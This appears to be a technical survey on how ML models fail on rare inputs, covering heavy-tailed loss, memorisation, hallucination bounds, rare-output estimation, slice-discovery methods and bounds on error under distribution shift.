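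For such errors, the relevant quantity is the probability that even one occurs. The Alignment Research Center notes that a system typically spends more time in deployment than in training, so a failure rate low enough to produce no catastrophe in training can still make one likely in deployment. At a failure rate of one in a billion, ten million training queries have a 1% chance of including a failure, while a single day of 2.5 billion deployed queries has a 92% chance.

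Christiano (2016) proposes making the catastrophic errors occur in simulation, where they do no harm. The proposal assumes a judge that can examine any record of the system's behaviour, even in hypothetical situations, and decide whether it is catastrophic. Before each real use, developers would search all possible environments for one in which the system causes a catastrophe, add that case to the training data with a penalty, and repeat until they found none. If the learning algorithm is competent, the number of corrections is limited by the time it needs to learn a policy that avoids catastrophes. The search is exponentially large, so a practical version would use a second AI system, an adversary trained to produce catastrophic cases. Christiano doubts that this would work on its own, because the adversary would have to find a catastrophic case whenever the real environment could produce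 one.

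## How unevenly is loss spread across examples in trained networks?

A predictor with an average excess loss of 0.0001 nats can still fail on an entire class of rare queries, but training may not produce such an extreme case. If trained networks spread their errors evenly, drastic errors would be far rarer than Markov's inequality permits. The frequency of drastic errors depends on the *tail* of the loss distribution, which describes how quickly the share of queries with a loss above t falls as t grows. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if this share falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

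Two invented distributions of excess loss, both with a mean of 0.0001 nats, show how much the tail can vary. In the first, the share of queries with an excess above t is e^(−t/0.0001). In the second, which is heavy-tailed, it is (1 + t/0.00005)^(−1.5).

| Excess loss of at least | Light tail, queries in a billion | Heavy tail, queries in a billion | Most that the average allows |
|---|---|---|---|
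| 0.001 nats | 45,000 | 10 million | 100 million |
| 0.01 nats | none | 350,000 | 10 million |
| 0.1 nats | none | 11,000 | 1 million |
| 2.76 nats | none | 77 | 36,000 |

The median excess loss is lower under the heavy tail, at 0.00003 nats, than under the light tail, at 0.00007. But under the heavy tail 77 queries in a billion get the drastic error, which would almost never happen under the light tail. The mean of L² is also infinite under the heavy tail, so the tighter bound that uses it is not available.

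### Loss on single tokens

Language models offer the most data on this question. They predict text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so every position in a document is a query with its own loss. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud and colleagues, 2023) recorded the losses of the Pythia family of models on about 10 million tokens of test text. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but they contributed little to the mean. Most of the mean came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats), meaning the model gave the true next token a probability between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000.

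These are raw log losses, which include a floor that no predictor can avoid. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found a severe long tail of token losses in a model fine-tuned on other models' written reasoning. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, frequent words among the top 10% of losses included "Perhaps", "probably" and "Another", which open a new line of thought. Several continuations are reasonable at such a point, so much of the loss there may be unavoidable. The shape of the tail also depends on how text is split into tokens. *SuperBPE* (2025) reports that a model whose tokens can span several words had far fewer very high losses than a model with ordinary tokens, and also fewer very low ones.

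Subtracting a second model's loss gives an approximation of the excess. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) did this with a reference model trained on carefully chosen text, then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model only on the 60% of tokens with the largest difference. Its average accuracy on mathematics tasks was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same collection of web pages. This suggests that training on the remaining tokens added little, though the high-quality text used to train the reference model may account for part of the gain. The difference only roughly approximates excess loss because the reference model also makes errors.

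Artificial tasks avoid the problem, since the researchers know the correct probabilities. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on a mixture of 500 subtasks. A code in each input identifies the subtask, and the answer is whether the number of ones among that subtask's three bits is odd or even. The input fully determines the answer, so all the loss is excess loss. The subtask frequencies follow a *power law*, with the i-th most common subtask appearing in proportion to i^(−1.4). The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and could learn each one only above some network size or amount of data.

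This pattern is close to the worst case for a given average excess loss. Suppose a network has learned the 400 most common subtasks perfectly and answers 0.5 on the other 100, which make up about 0.7% of queries. Its average excess loss is then 0.7% of 0.693 nats, or about 0.0046 nats, even though it is useless on a fifth of the subtasks. No network with the same average could have an excess of 0.693 nats on a larger share of queries.

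The pattern is less clear-cut in natural language. Michaud and colleagues found some tokens whose loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, and the losses did not divide into two groups. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern closer to that of the artificial task. Wang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss of each token in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss typically stayed on a high plateau, fell over a short interval and then stayed on a lower one. The drop came early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer, and the distribution of learning times was heavy-tailed. The fitted curves closely reproduced the average loss, but Wang and colleagues use the S-shape to identify each token's main drop and don't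 claim that it is the exact form.

Across repeated runs with different random seeds, the loss on a given token fell at about the same point in training. The errors that remain when training stops therefore fall on particular kinds of text that the model has yet to learn, and a second model trained in the same way would probably make many of the same errors. Comparing the two models' answers would then reveal few of them.

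The training algorithm can add a bias against rare outcomes. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) trained a small language model on sequences from a known random process with 2,048 tokens, so the true excess loss could be measured. Wherever the training loss is stationary, the average probability given to each token should equal its frequency in the data. With Adam, a standard algorithm that rescales each update by a running average of past squared gradients, the model gave rare tokens much less. The mean natural log of the ratio of probability to frequency was −2.72, a factor of about 15. This was with the averaging parameter β₂ set to 0.95, the value Wang and colleagues used in their main run. At 0.999, which averages over many more steps, the bias was too small to measure. Nobody has shown that large models understate rare outcomes by a similar factor. If they do,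 understating such small probabilities would add little to the average loss.

### Does a better average shrink the tail?

As the Pythia models grew from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, a larger fraction of tokens reached a loss near zero. But the tokens that contributed most to the average still had losses between 5 and 10 bits. The average therefore fell partly because fewer tokens had high losses. Since the losses didn't all shrink in proportion, halving the average wouldn't necessarily halve the largest errors.

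Some tokens even get worse as the average improves. Lin and colleagues continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages and tracked about 320,000 test tokens. The loss stayed low on 51% of them, fell on 26%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes how a total can hide such changes by writing the loss as

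p_freq · L_freq + p_rare · L_rare,

where the first term covers frequent tokens and the second covers rare ones. If rare tokens make up 5% of the text and their loss rises by a whole nat, the total still falls as long as the loss on frequent tokens drops by more than about 0.05 nats.

The tail can also improve while the average hardly changes. *SuperBPE* cites earlier work in which models kept getting better at practical tasks after their overall loss had levelled off, because they were improving on a narrow and difficult part of the data. None of these studies shows the tail shrinking in proportion to the average, and for natural text they could not test this for excess loss, because the lowest achievable loss is unknown. A developer who halves ε halves Markov's limit on drastic errors, but has no empirical basis for assuming that the actual number also halves.

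### Rare groups and memorised examples

Rare queries are hard partly because the training data contain few examples of them. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that accuracy is often limited mainly by too little data on unusual cases, rather than by noise in the labels. In his account, a dataset consists of many subpopulations, most of them rare, and these rare ones form the "long tail" of the frequency distribution. A learning algorithm *memorises* an example if the trained model gets it right but would probably get it wrong without having trained on it.

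Suppose a classifier learns to name dog breeds from 10,000 photographs. A fifth of all photographs show one of 2,000 rare breeds, each appearing in one of every 10,000 photographs, and the classifier can't recognise a breed it has never seen. On average, about 736 of the rare breeds appear exactly once in the training data and another 736 never appear. The missing breeds cause an error rate of 7.4% on new photographs, whatever the algorithm does. An algorithm that ignores single examples as possible noise also fails on the breeds seen once, which doubles the error rate to 14.7%.

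The algorithm has no way to identify which single examples will be useful. One may come from a breed that will turn up again, another from a breed so rare that it never will, and a third may have the wrong label. Memorising all of them can still be the best policy, because the useless ones rarely affect later answers. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, similarly says that a model probably memorises all examples from the tail, but only some of them help with a test example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) builds on Feldman's paper and later work by Feldman and Zhang, and suggests that memorised examples can also help a model handle combinations of rare features. However, the theory assumes particular distributions of subpopulations, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how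 far the results extend to more typical datasets.

Memorisation is riskier for a predictor that outputs probabilities than for one that outputs labels. One correctly labelled photograph is enough to learn what a breed looks like, but seeing one outcome gives little information about its probability. Suppose a rare kind of patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and the only such patient in the data was healthy. A model that memorises that case will put the risk far too low for the next patient of the same kind.

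### Facts seen once

Some facts, such as a person's birthday, can't be worked out from other facts, so a model that has never encountered them can only guess. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a lower limit on errors for such *arbitrary facts*. The result applies to models that are *calibrated*, meaning roughly that the probabilities they assign match actual frequencies, and it requires that no single fact be too probable. Such a model generates false statements of this kind at a rate at least close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data, even if those data contain no errors.

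The connection between facts seen once and facts never seen goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a fact has probability p of being the subject of any one training example, and there are N examples. The expected number of appearances that are the fact's only one is Np(1 − p)^(N−1). Dividing by N gives the fact's expected contribution to the share of examples that are unique:

p(1 − p)^(N−1).

Suppose each of N independent training examples states a particular fact with probability p. The expected share of examples that are the fact's only mention is p(1 − p)^(N−1). The probability that the fact is absent from the training data and then comes up in the next query is p(1 − p)^N, which is almost the same when p is small. Summed over all facts, the share of examples whose fact appears only once therefore estimates the probability that the next query concerns a fact absent from the training data.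 If 20% of the birthday statements in the data concern a person mentioned only once, about 20% of new birthday queries from the same distribution will concern someone the model has never encountered.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) extends the result to questions and answers. It derives a lower bound on errors from the share of prompts that appear once in training with an answer other than "I don't know". The bound holds for any training algorithm with a probability of at least 99%. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear more than once, such as references to published books, or on systematic facts such as sums, so those errors need a different explanation.

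A model can state a false birthday even when its probabilities are good. If the target P is the probability that the training data justify, the right answer for an unknown birthday is about 1/365 for each day. This answer has a log loss of 5.9 nats (8.5 bits) but no excess loss. The error arises when the model has to name one date. A predictor that reports probabilities can avoid the error by spreading them across many dates, though the user then gets a correct but uninformative answer.

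More data reduces the share of unfamiliar facts only slowly. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studies a simplified case in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to i^(−α). With N samples, the model has seen most items with a frequency above about 1/N, which reaches down to a rank of about N^(1/α). The items beyond that rank have a total frequency proportional to

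N^(−(1 − 1/α)).

Halving this share takes eight times as much data when α = 1.5 and 32 times as much when α = 1.25. According to the paper, the same should hold for concepts in text, so however much data a model trains on, adding more will keep introducing new phenomena that appear only once.

### Estimating failures that no sample contains

A tester who can't sample enough queries to observe a failure can try to estimate its probability indirectly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four methods for doing this on small models with one, two or four layers. The methods estimated how often a model would rank a particular token first on inputs drawn at random from a specified distribution. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true frequencies, and chose tokens with frequencies between one in a billion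 and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find such an event.

Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that make the target token more likely. The other two extrapolate from the model's internal activity. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each recorded activity pattern into two components and combines components from different inputs to turn n recorded patterns into n² artificial ones.

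Importance sampling gave the lowest errors. On the four-layer model, its better version was off by a factor of about 5 (root mean square), compared with 14 for always guessing the best-fitting constant. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true frequencies, which a developer would not know.

Each approach relies on an assumption that can fail. Importance sampling must find at least one input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, where finding such an input is infeasible although the probability of each output is easy to work out. The recombination method treats the two components as independent. Its results improved with larger samples but levelled off while still worse than importance sampling's, so the components are evidently not independent.

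*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the test without the fitted adjustment. The importance-sampling estimates were often zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method overestimated, especially for those tokens. The paper proposes a third approach that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. This approach was more accurate on average, but its errors varied more from token to token, and a poor model of the tail of the internal activity led to some severe underestimates. When the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, the recombination method did best because it tends to overestimate, which may be preferable in a safety test.

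Jones and colleagues worked with full-sized models and extrapolated over the number of queries. They converted each test query's probability p of a harmful output to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory allows three types of distribution for the highest of many scores. The forecasts assume one type, the Gumbel distribution, for which the share S of queries scoring above ψ eventually follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

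ln S = aψ + b.

They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores, then used the fit to estimate the score that one query in n should exceed. Their tests used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000, and some other tests extended to 500,000.

For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which amounts to predicting the tail from typical behaviour. The average error in forecasting the worst query was a factor of about 50 for the straight line and 250 for the bell curve. The bell curve underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line. The gap was much wider in forecasts of how often queries would exceed a given level of risk, where the line was off by a factor of about 6. The bell curve's error there rose from a factor of 2,000 with 100 test queries to 11,000 with 1,000, so more data on typical queries made its forecast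 of the tail worse.

Even the better method makes some errors much larger than its average. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of its worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average factor of 50 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The Gumbel assumption may also be wrong. Even if it is right, the straight line holds only far enough into the tail, and the ten highest scores may not reach that far. Some of the curves Jones and colleagues measured by repeated sampling were not straight.

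Both groups estimate failures that a program can recognise, such as a particular token or the name of a chemical ingredient. Recognising a badly wrong probability requires knowing the correct one, so the same approach could estimate the tail of the excess loss only with queries whose correct probabilities are known.

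## How can groups of inputs on which a model fails be found?

A developer can give an important class of queries extra weight in training only after someone has identified the class. Labels in medical imaging are often too broad for this. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and subsolid tumours, at the centre of the lung and at its edge, and a model may detect some of these far better than others. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this problem *hidden stratification*. Nobody has marked the subgroups within a label, so nobody measures the model's performance on each.

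The models examined were trained on three collections of X-rays. The table gives either *sensitivity*, the share of actual cases that the model detects, or *AUC*, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Measure | All cases | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 0.981 | Cervical 0.911, subtle 0.900 |
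| Abnormal limb X-ray | AUC | 0.91 | Surgical hardware 0.98, degenerative disease 0.76 |
| Collapsed lung | AUC | 0.87 | With chest drain 0.94, without 0.77 |

The hip model missed about 12 of 643 fractures, including about 7 of the 81 cervical fractures. Poor labels may explain part of the gap for degenerative disease, since only 60% of those cases were labeled "abnormal".

The chest result is the most worrying. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a drain, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one. When the model predicted a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time on X-rays with a drain and 60% of the time on those without. It had apparently learned to use the drain as a cue. Patients without a drain most need the diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, and the overall AUC is most misleading for them.

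For the hip and limb X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used subgroup labels from a radiologist, which can only reveal subgroups that the labeller thought of. For the chest X-rays, a radiologist looked through the model's errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. This method doesn't require a list of subgroups in advance, but a rare subgroup may produce too few errors to show a pattern. The researchers also tried a simple clustering algorithm. Among the X-rays of collapsed lungs, it produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of images had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. On the limb X-rays, the clusters barely differed in the subgroups they contained.

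### Slice discovery step by step

*Slice discovery* methods automate this search. A complete procedure has four steps:

1. Turn each test input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed by a neural network so that similar inputs get similar lists.
2. Cluster the embeddings, taking the model's errors into account, to find inputs that resemble each other and that the model often gets wrong.
3. Describe each cluster in words, such as "collapsed lung without a drain".
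4. Gather new inputs that match the description and measure the model's error rate on them.

The embedding limits which groups can be found, because a group whose members are scattered across it will not form a cluster. The main methods differ in what they assume about the embedding.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called George, which uses the internal features of the model under test. Sohoni and colleagues argue that because the model's answer is a fixed function of its features, the model would do equally well on two subgroups with the same distribution of features. If its accuracy differs between two subgroups, the features must therefore separate them to some degree.

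That degree may be too small for a clean cluster. One of their models classified celebrity portraits as blond or not blond, with 95.7% accuracy overall but only 40.3% on blond men. George found a cluster containing about 88% of the blond men, but they made up only about 14% of it. Accuracy on the worst cluster was 56.7%, which overstates the accuracy on blond men but is much closer to it than the overall figure. With embeddings from a separate, pretrained image model, the share of blond men in the cluster rose to 93%. But on the other datasets, the model's own features worked better.

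d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, also use the model's final layer, and assume that similar inputs lie in one contiguous region of it. Their method searches for the region with the highest average loss. An input with embedding zᵢ gets the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ|zᵢ − μ|², 0),

where μ is the centre of the region and a larger τ makes it smaller. The program adjusts both to maximise the weighted average loss, Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, while keeping the total weight Σ kᵢ above a minimum size S. Without that minimum, the region could shrink onto the single worst input. To find further regions, the program reduces the losses it has already accounted for and searches again.

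On Amazon reviews, Spotlight found a group of reviews written in Spanish, which a model trained on English consistently classified as negative. The reviews with the highest individual losses were almost all mislabelled, so someone reading only those would have missed the pattern. But d'Eon and colleagues set the minimum group size at 2% of the data for images and 5% for other inputs, because smaller groups had no visible theme. A class that makes up 0.001% of queries could account for at most 1/2,000 of a group containing 2% of the data.

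*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses an embedding that places images and text in the same space, so that a picture lies near its caption. This requires a suitable pretrained network or enough pairs of inputs and texts to train one. The texts must also mention the features that matter. For chest X-rays, the texts were radiologists' reports.

Domino then fits 25 clusters to the data. The contribution of input i to the likelihood of cluster j is

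P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · [P(yᵢ | j) · P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ,

where yᵢ is the true label and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. A large γ favours clusters with the same kind of error, while a small one favours clusters of similar inputs. Domino keeps the clusters in which labels and predictions differ most. To describe a cluster, it averages the embeddings, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the remainder from a list of thousands.

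### Tests on known slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,235 cases, each with a dataset, a trained model and a known slice on which the model's accuracy was at least 10 points lower. Of these, 984 used ordinary photographs, 221 chest X-rays and 30 recordings of brain activity. Each slice had one of three causes: the subgroup was rare (1% to 10% of its class), the label was correlated with another feature, as with the drains, or many of the subgroup's labels were wrong.

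Domino identified 36% of the known slices, while earlier methods identified at most 23%. On photographs, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first for 35% of the rare slices and about 40% of the others. Rare slices were generally the hardest to find. For slices caused by a correlation, sorting the inputs by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's clustering.

The benchmark also tested the assumption behind George and Spotlight. On photographs, the trained model's own features did nearly 15 points worse than the external embeddings on the share of the ten top-ranked inputs in a discovered slice that belonged to the true slice. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, probably because a model that relies on a feature has to represent it.

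A trained model may also fail on slices other than the known one, so this kind of benchmark cannot show how many of a method's discoveries are false. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, avoided this problem by using synthetic images of coloured shapes. They mislabelled chosen groups in training, which produced 100 fully known sets of failures, each with one to three slices. They then repeated the test on real photographs, where they could count only the slices they had planted. Barlow is an earlier method based on decision trees. The paper's own method, PlaneSpot, compresses the model's features to two dimensions before clustering.

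| Method | Slices found, synthetic images | False discoveries, synthetic images | Slices found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The methods found far fewer slices in photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues had relaxed the criterion for a match. They also did worse on models with more slices, and most had more trouble with narrowly defined slices. Many of their failures came from merging several true slices into one. It is still unclear whether model failures planted with wrong labels resemble natural ones.

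Known slices can contain smaller ones. *CB-SLICE* (2026) gives the example of blond men, who might include young men and men with rosy cheeks as separate problem groups. So it scores discovered slices by how pure they are, not by whether a single one contains the whole known slice. Discovered slices can therefore score high even if they miss part of the known slice.

### From a cluster to a correct description

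Plumb and colleagues point out that clustering by errors can mislead. Suppose a model is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that looks for high-error groups might return only the 10% that the model gets wrong. Someone who sees that these photographs all show zebras with people could conclude that the model always fails on such photographs.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often people draw such false conclusions. They showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a train. Some groups came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of errors. The students wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then looked for more photographs matching each description. They counted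 a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object.

The researchers found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the descriptions. Of the descriptions based on Domino, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. How well a description fitted the group did not predict whether it was correct. Among descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two algorithms.

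The students also disagreed. The three students who saw a given group all described the same problem in only 25% of cases, and gave three different answers in 30%. A developer who skips the fourth step could therefore spend money collecting training data for a problem that doesn't exist.

### Language models that propose failure groups

Most early methods dealt with image classifiers. Several newer ones look for failures of language models or use a language model to name a model's failures. *EvalTree* (2025) lists weak capabilities in plain language, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles", and requires that the model score poorly on questions testing each one. *BehaviorBox* (2025) extends slice finding to text prediction, where a model has many more possible outputs than a classifier.

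A language model can either describe clusters that another program has found or read the failed examples and propose a pattern directly. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) compares both approaches on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, including a version in which GPT-4o is shown correct answers alongside the failures. The correct answers matter because a property shared by all the failures may be just as common among the successes. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model first suggests relations between objects in an image that might cause errors, a second model finds matching cases, and a statistical test checks whether errors are more common there.

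An algorithm can also reduce the number of errors that people need to label. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers of toxic comments, which may do badly on comments about a particular demographic group. A program chooses which errors to show an annotator, who says whether they belong to the same slice. On several slices, the program reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the membership labels.

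Some programs write test inputs, so they can reach combinations that would almost never appear in a random sample. *FailureAtlas* (2025) did this for image generators by building prompts from objects and attributes. It explored 439,467 combinations for the model Stable Diffusion 1.5 and counted 247,430 of them, or 56%, as error slices. In one of these, the model gave the background and a clock the right colours only 57% of the time. This approach requires a way to grade the answers that takes little effort.

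*ProbeLLM* (2026) also generates questions and sorts the resulting failures into clusters. Among the models tested, those with higher error rates tended to have more clusters (correlation 0.864), and the paper concludes that weaker models fail in more varied ways. But a clustering program may produce more clusters because it has more errors to sort, so the correlation is limited evidence for that conclusion.

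### How many examples a slice needs

Whatever method proposes a slice, the tester needs enough examples from it to tell a real failure from chance. Suppose a model errs on 5% of all queries but on 20% of those in one slice, and the tester has 10,000 labelled queries, of which 100 (1%) are in the slice. If the slice's error rate were also 5%, it would contain about 5 errors, and the probability of 10 or more would be 2.8%. A tester who named this slice in advance could therefore require 10 errors and keep the risk of a false alarm below 5%. At its actual error rate of 20%, the slice would contain about 20 errors and would reach that threshold 99.8% of the time.

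If the tester searches 10,000 candidate slices of this size with the same threshold, about 280 will pass by chance even if the model has no slices. The *Bonferroni correction* limits the false-alarm probability for each of k candidates to 0.05/k. By the union bound, the probability of any false alarm is then at most 5%. For 10,000 candidates, the limit is 0.000005 per test, which raises the threshold to 18 errors in 100 queries.

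| Test queries in the slice | Chance of detecting it if named in advance | Chance of detecting it among 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% (10 errors needed) | 73% (18 needed) |
| 50 | 95% (6 needed) | 29% (12 needed) |
| 10 | 32% (3 needed) | 0.6% (6 needed) |

Searching 10,000 times as many candidates slightly less than doubles the number of errors needed in the first row. Rarity is the greater obstacle. Even if the model gets every query in a slice wrong, the sample must include at least five of them to pass the corrected test, because at the average error rate of 5%, four errors in a row have a probability of 0.05⁴, or 0.00000625, which is too high. If the slice makes up 0.001% of queries, a random sample would have to contain 500,000 labelled queries to include five from the slice on average.

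The correction assumes that the list of candidate groups was fixed before anyone looked at the errors. A clustering program has no such list, because it forms groups around the errors in the data and could have formed an enormous number of others. Testing the proposed groups on fresh data solves this problem. If the program proposes 25 groups, the tester only has to correct for 25 tests. With 100 new queries in each group, 13 errors are enough to confirm a group, and a group with a 20% error rate reaches that number 97% of the time. This requires a second labelled sample, which must be as large as the first if the tester cannot seek out queries from the group.

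Testing a predictor of probabilities takes even more data, because the tester has to compare its average prediction in a slice with how often the event happened. If the predictor gives a risk of 0.1% for each of 1,000 queries and the true risk is 1%, the tester can expect about 10 events instead of one. With 100 queries, there would usually be one event or none. The comparison can also miss errors if the predictor overstates some risks in the slice and understates others.

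### When a search finds nothing

A slice that passes a corrected test on fresh data is strong evidence that the model fails there. The developer can then give that slice extra weight in training or train the model to do well on its worst group. An empty search is much weaker evidence that no slices exist. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has one slice like those in Domino's benchmark. If the method would find such a slice 36% of the time and produces no false alarms, an empty search lowers that chance only to 0.32/0.82, or 39%. The chance would fall even less for slices rarer than those in the benchmark.

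A random test that finds no errors puts an upper limit on the failure rate, by the 3/n rule, but a search that finds no failing groups does not. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security, and advise them to keep testing on accurately labelled, representative samples. Plumb and colleagues cite research in which fixing a model on one slice often made it worse on others, so developers have to search again after each repair.

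## What happens to an average bound when the queries change?

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early handwriting-recognition competition in which the training samples came from Census workers and the official test samples came from high-school students. Systems with an error rate below 1% on the Census workers' writing did substantially worse on the students', though only the inputs had changed. Most of the limits on bad answers derived so far hold for queries drawn from the training distribution π, but users draw theirs from the deployment distribution λ.

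The average excess loss in deployment is Σ λ(x) L(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by π(x) gives the *transfer identity*:

Σ λ(x) L(x) = Σ π(x) w(x) L(x), where w(x) = λ(x)/π(x).

The *density ratio* w(x) is how many times as likely a query x is in deployment as in training. Suppose a second clinic adopts the first clinic's blood test, which is wrong for half of the carriers, and 40% of its patients are carriers instead of 2%. The ratio is 20 for carriers and about 0.61 for everyone else. Carriers and non-carriers each contributed one percentage point to the first clinic's 2% error rate, so the error rate at the second is 20 × 1% + 0.61 × 1%, or about 21%.

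The identity requires every deployment query to have a positive probability in training. It also assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that the frequency of queries changes but the correct answer to each stays the same. If a disease becomes more common, the same patient record may justify a higher probability of that disease. In that case, L(x) changes and none of the ratio bounds below applies.

### Three bounds from the density ratio

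A developer who knows ε but not which queries carry the loss can still bound the right-hand side of the identity. If no ratio exceeds W, replacing each w(x) with W gives

deployment average ≤ W · ε.

If the largest ratio of a query's deployment probability to its training probability is 100, an average excess loss of 0.0001 nats in training could rise to at most 0.01 nats in deployment. The largest possible share of queries with drastic 2.76-nat errors rises from 0.0036% to 0.36%. Suppose a class makes up 0.1% of training queries and 10% of deployment queries. If all the excess loss falls inside the class, the deployment average is exactly 0.01 nats. If it all falls outside, the average drops slightly to 0.00009 nats. This bound is most useful when the developer knows how the mix of queries will change, as with the two clinics.

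A few queries with enormous ratios make W useless even if they hardly matter in deployment. The variance of the ratio is less sensitive to them. The mean of w under π is always 1, because Σ π(x) · λ(x)/π(x) = Σ λ(x) = 1. Its variance under π is the *chi-squared divergence*,

χ² = Σ π(x)(w(x) − 1)²,

so the mean of w² is 1 + χ². If the loss always lies between 0 and B, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

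deployment average ≤ √(Σ π(x) w(x)²) · √(Σ π(x) L(x)²) ≤ √((1 + χ²) B ε).

The last step uses L² ≤ B · L, which requires L to be at most B. Log loss has no upper limit, so the developer has to impose one. If the predictor's answers stay between 0.001 and 0.999, B = 6.9. Alternatively, the developer can count any excess loss above 1 nat as 1 nat, which gives B = 1 without raising the average.

Suppose a class makes up one training query in a million and one deployment query in a thousand. Its ratio is 1,000, so the largest-ratio bound is 0.1. But 1 + χ² is only about 2, so with B = 1 the variance bound is 0.014. The drawback of the variance bound is that it scales with the square root of ε, so even with no shift it is 0.01, a hundred times the true average.

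If χ² is infinite, a bound may still be available from D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from λ to π. This is the average of ln w(x) over deployment queries. For any s > 0, the concavity of the logarithm gives

ln Σ π(x) e^(sL(x)) ≥ Σ λ(x)(sL(x) − ln w(x)) = s · (deployment average) − D.

The curve e^(sL) lies below the straight line that joins its values at L = 0 and L = B, so its mean under π is at most 1 + (ε/B)(e^(sB) − 1). Choosing s = ln(B/ε)/B keeps this mean below 2, and rearranging gives

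deployment average ≤ B · (D + ln 2)/ln(B/ε).

This bound depends on ε only through its logarithm. With B = 1 and a divergence of 1 nat, the bound is 0.18, and halving it requires reducing ε from 0.0001 to 0.00000001. The bound is far stronger if the developer can show that the loss has a light tail. For the invented light-tailed distribution with the same ε, the mean of e^(5000L) is 2, so the deployment average is at most (1 + ln 2)/5000, or 0.00034 nats. There is little reason to expect such a tail in the token losses of language models.

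### Many small shifts

Suppose each query consists of 100 independent numbers, and in training each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In deployment every mean is 0.3 higher. For any single number, the two curves overlap almost completely. But the ratio for a whole query is

w(x) = e^(0.3(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀) − 4.5),

which has no maximum, so the largest-ratio bound does not apply. With n numbers per query, 1 + χ² = e^(0.09n) and D = 0.045n. The table uses ε = 0.0001 and B = 1.

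| Numbers per query | 1 + χ² | Variance bound | Kullback–Leibler bound | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.010 | 0.080 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 2.46 | 0.016 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 8,100 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 10^39 | vacuous | vacuous | 1.00 |

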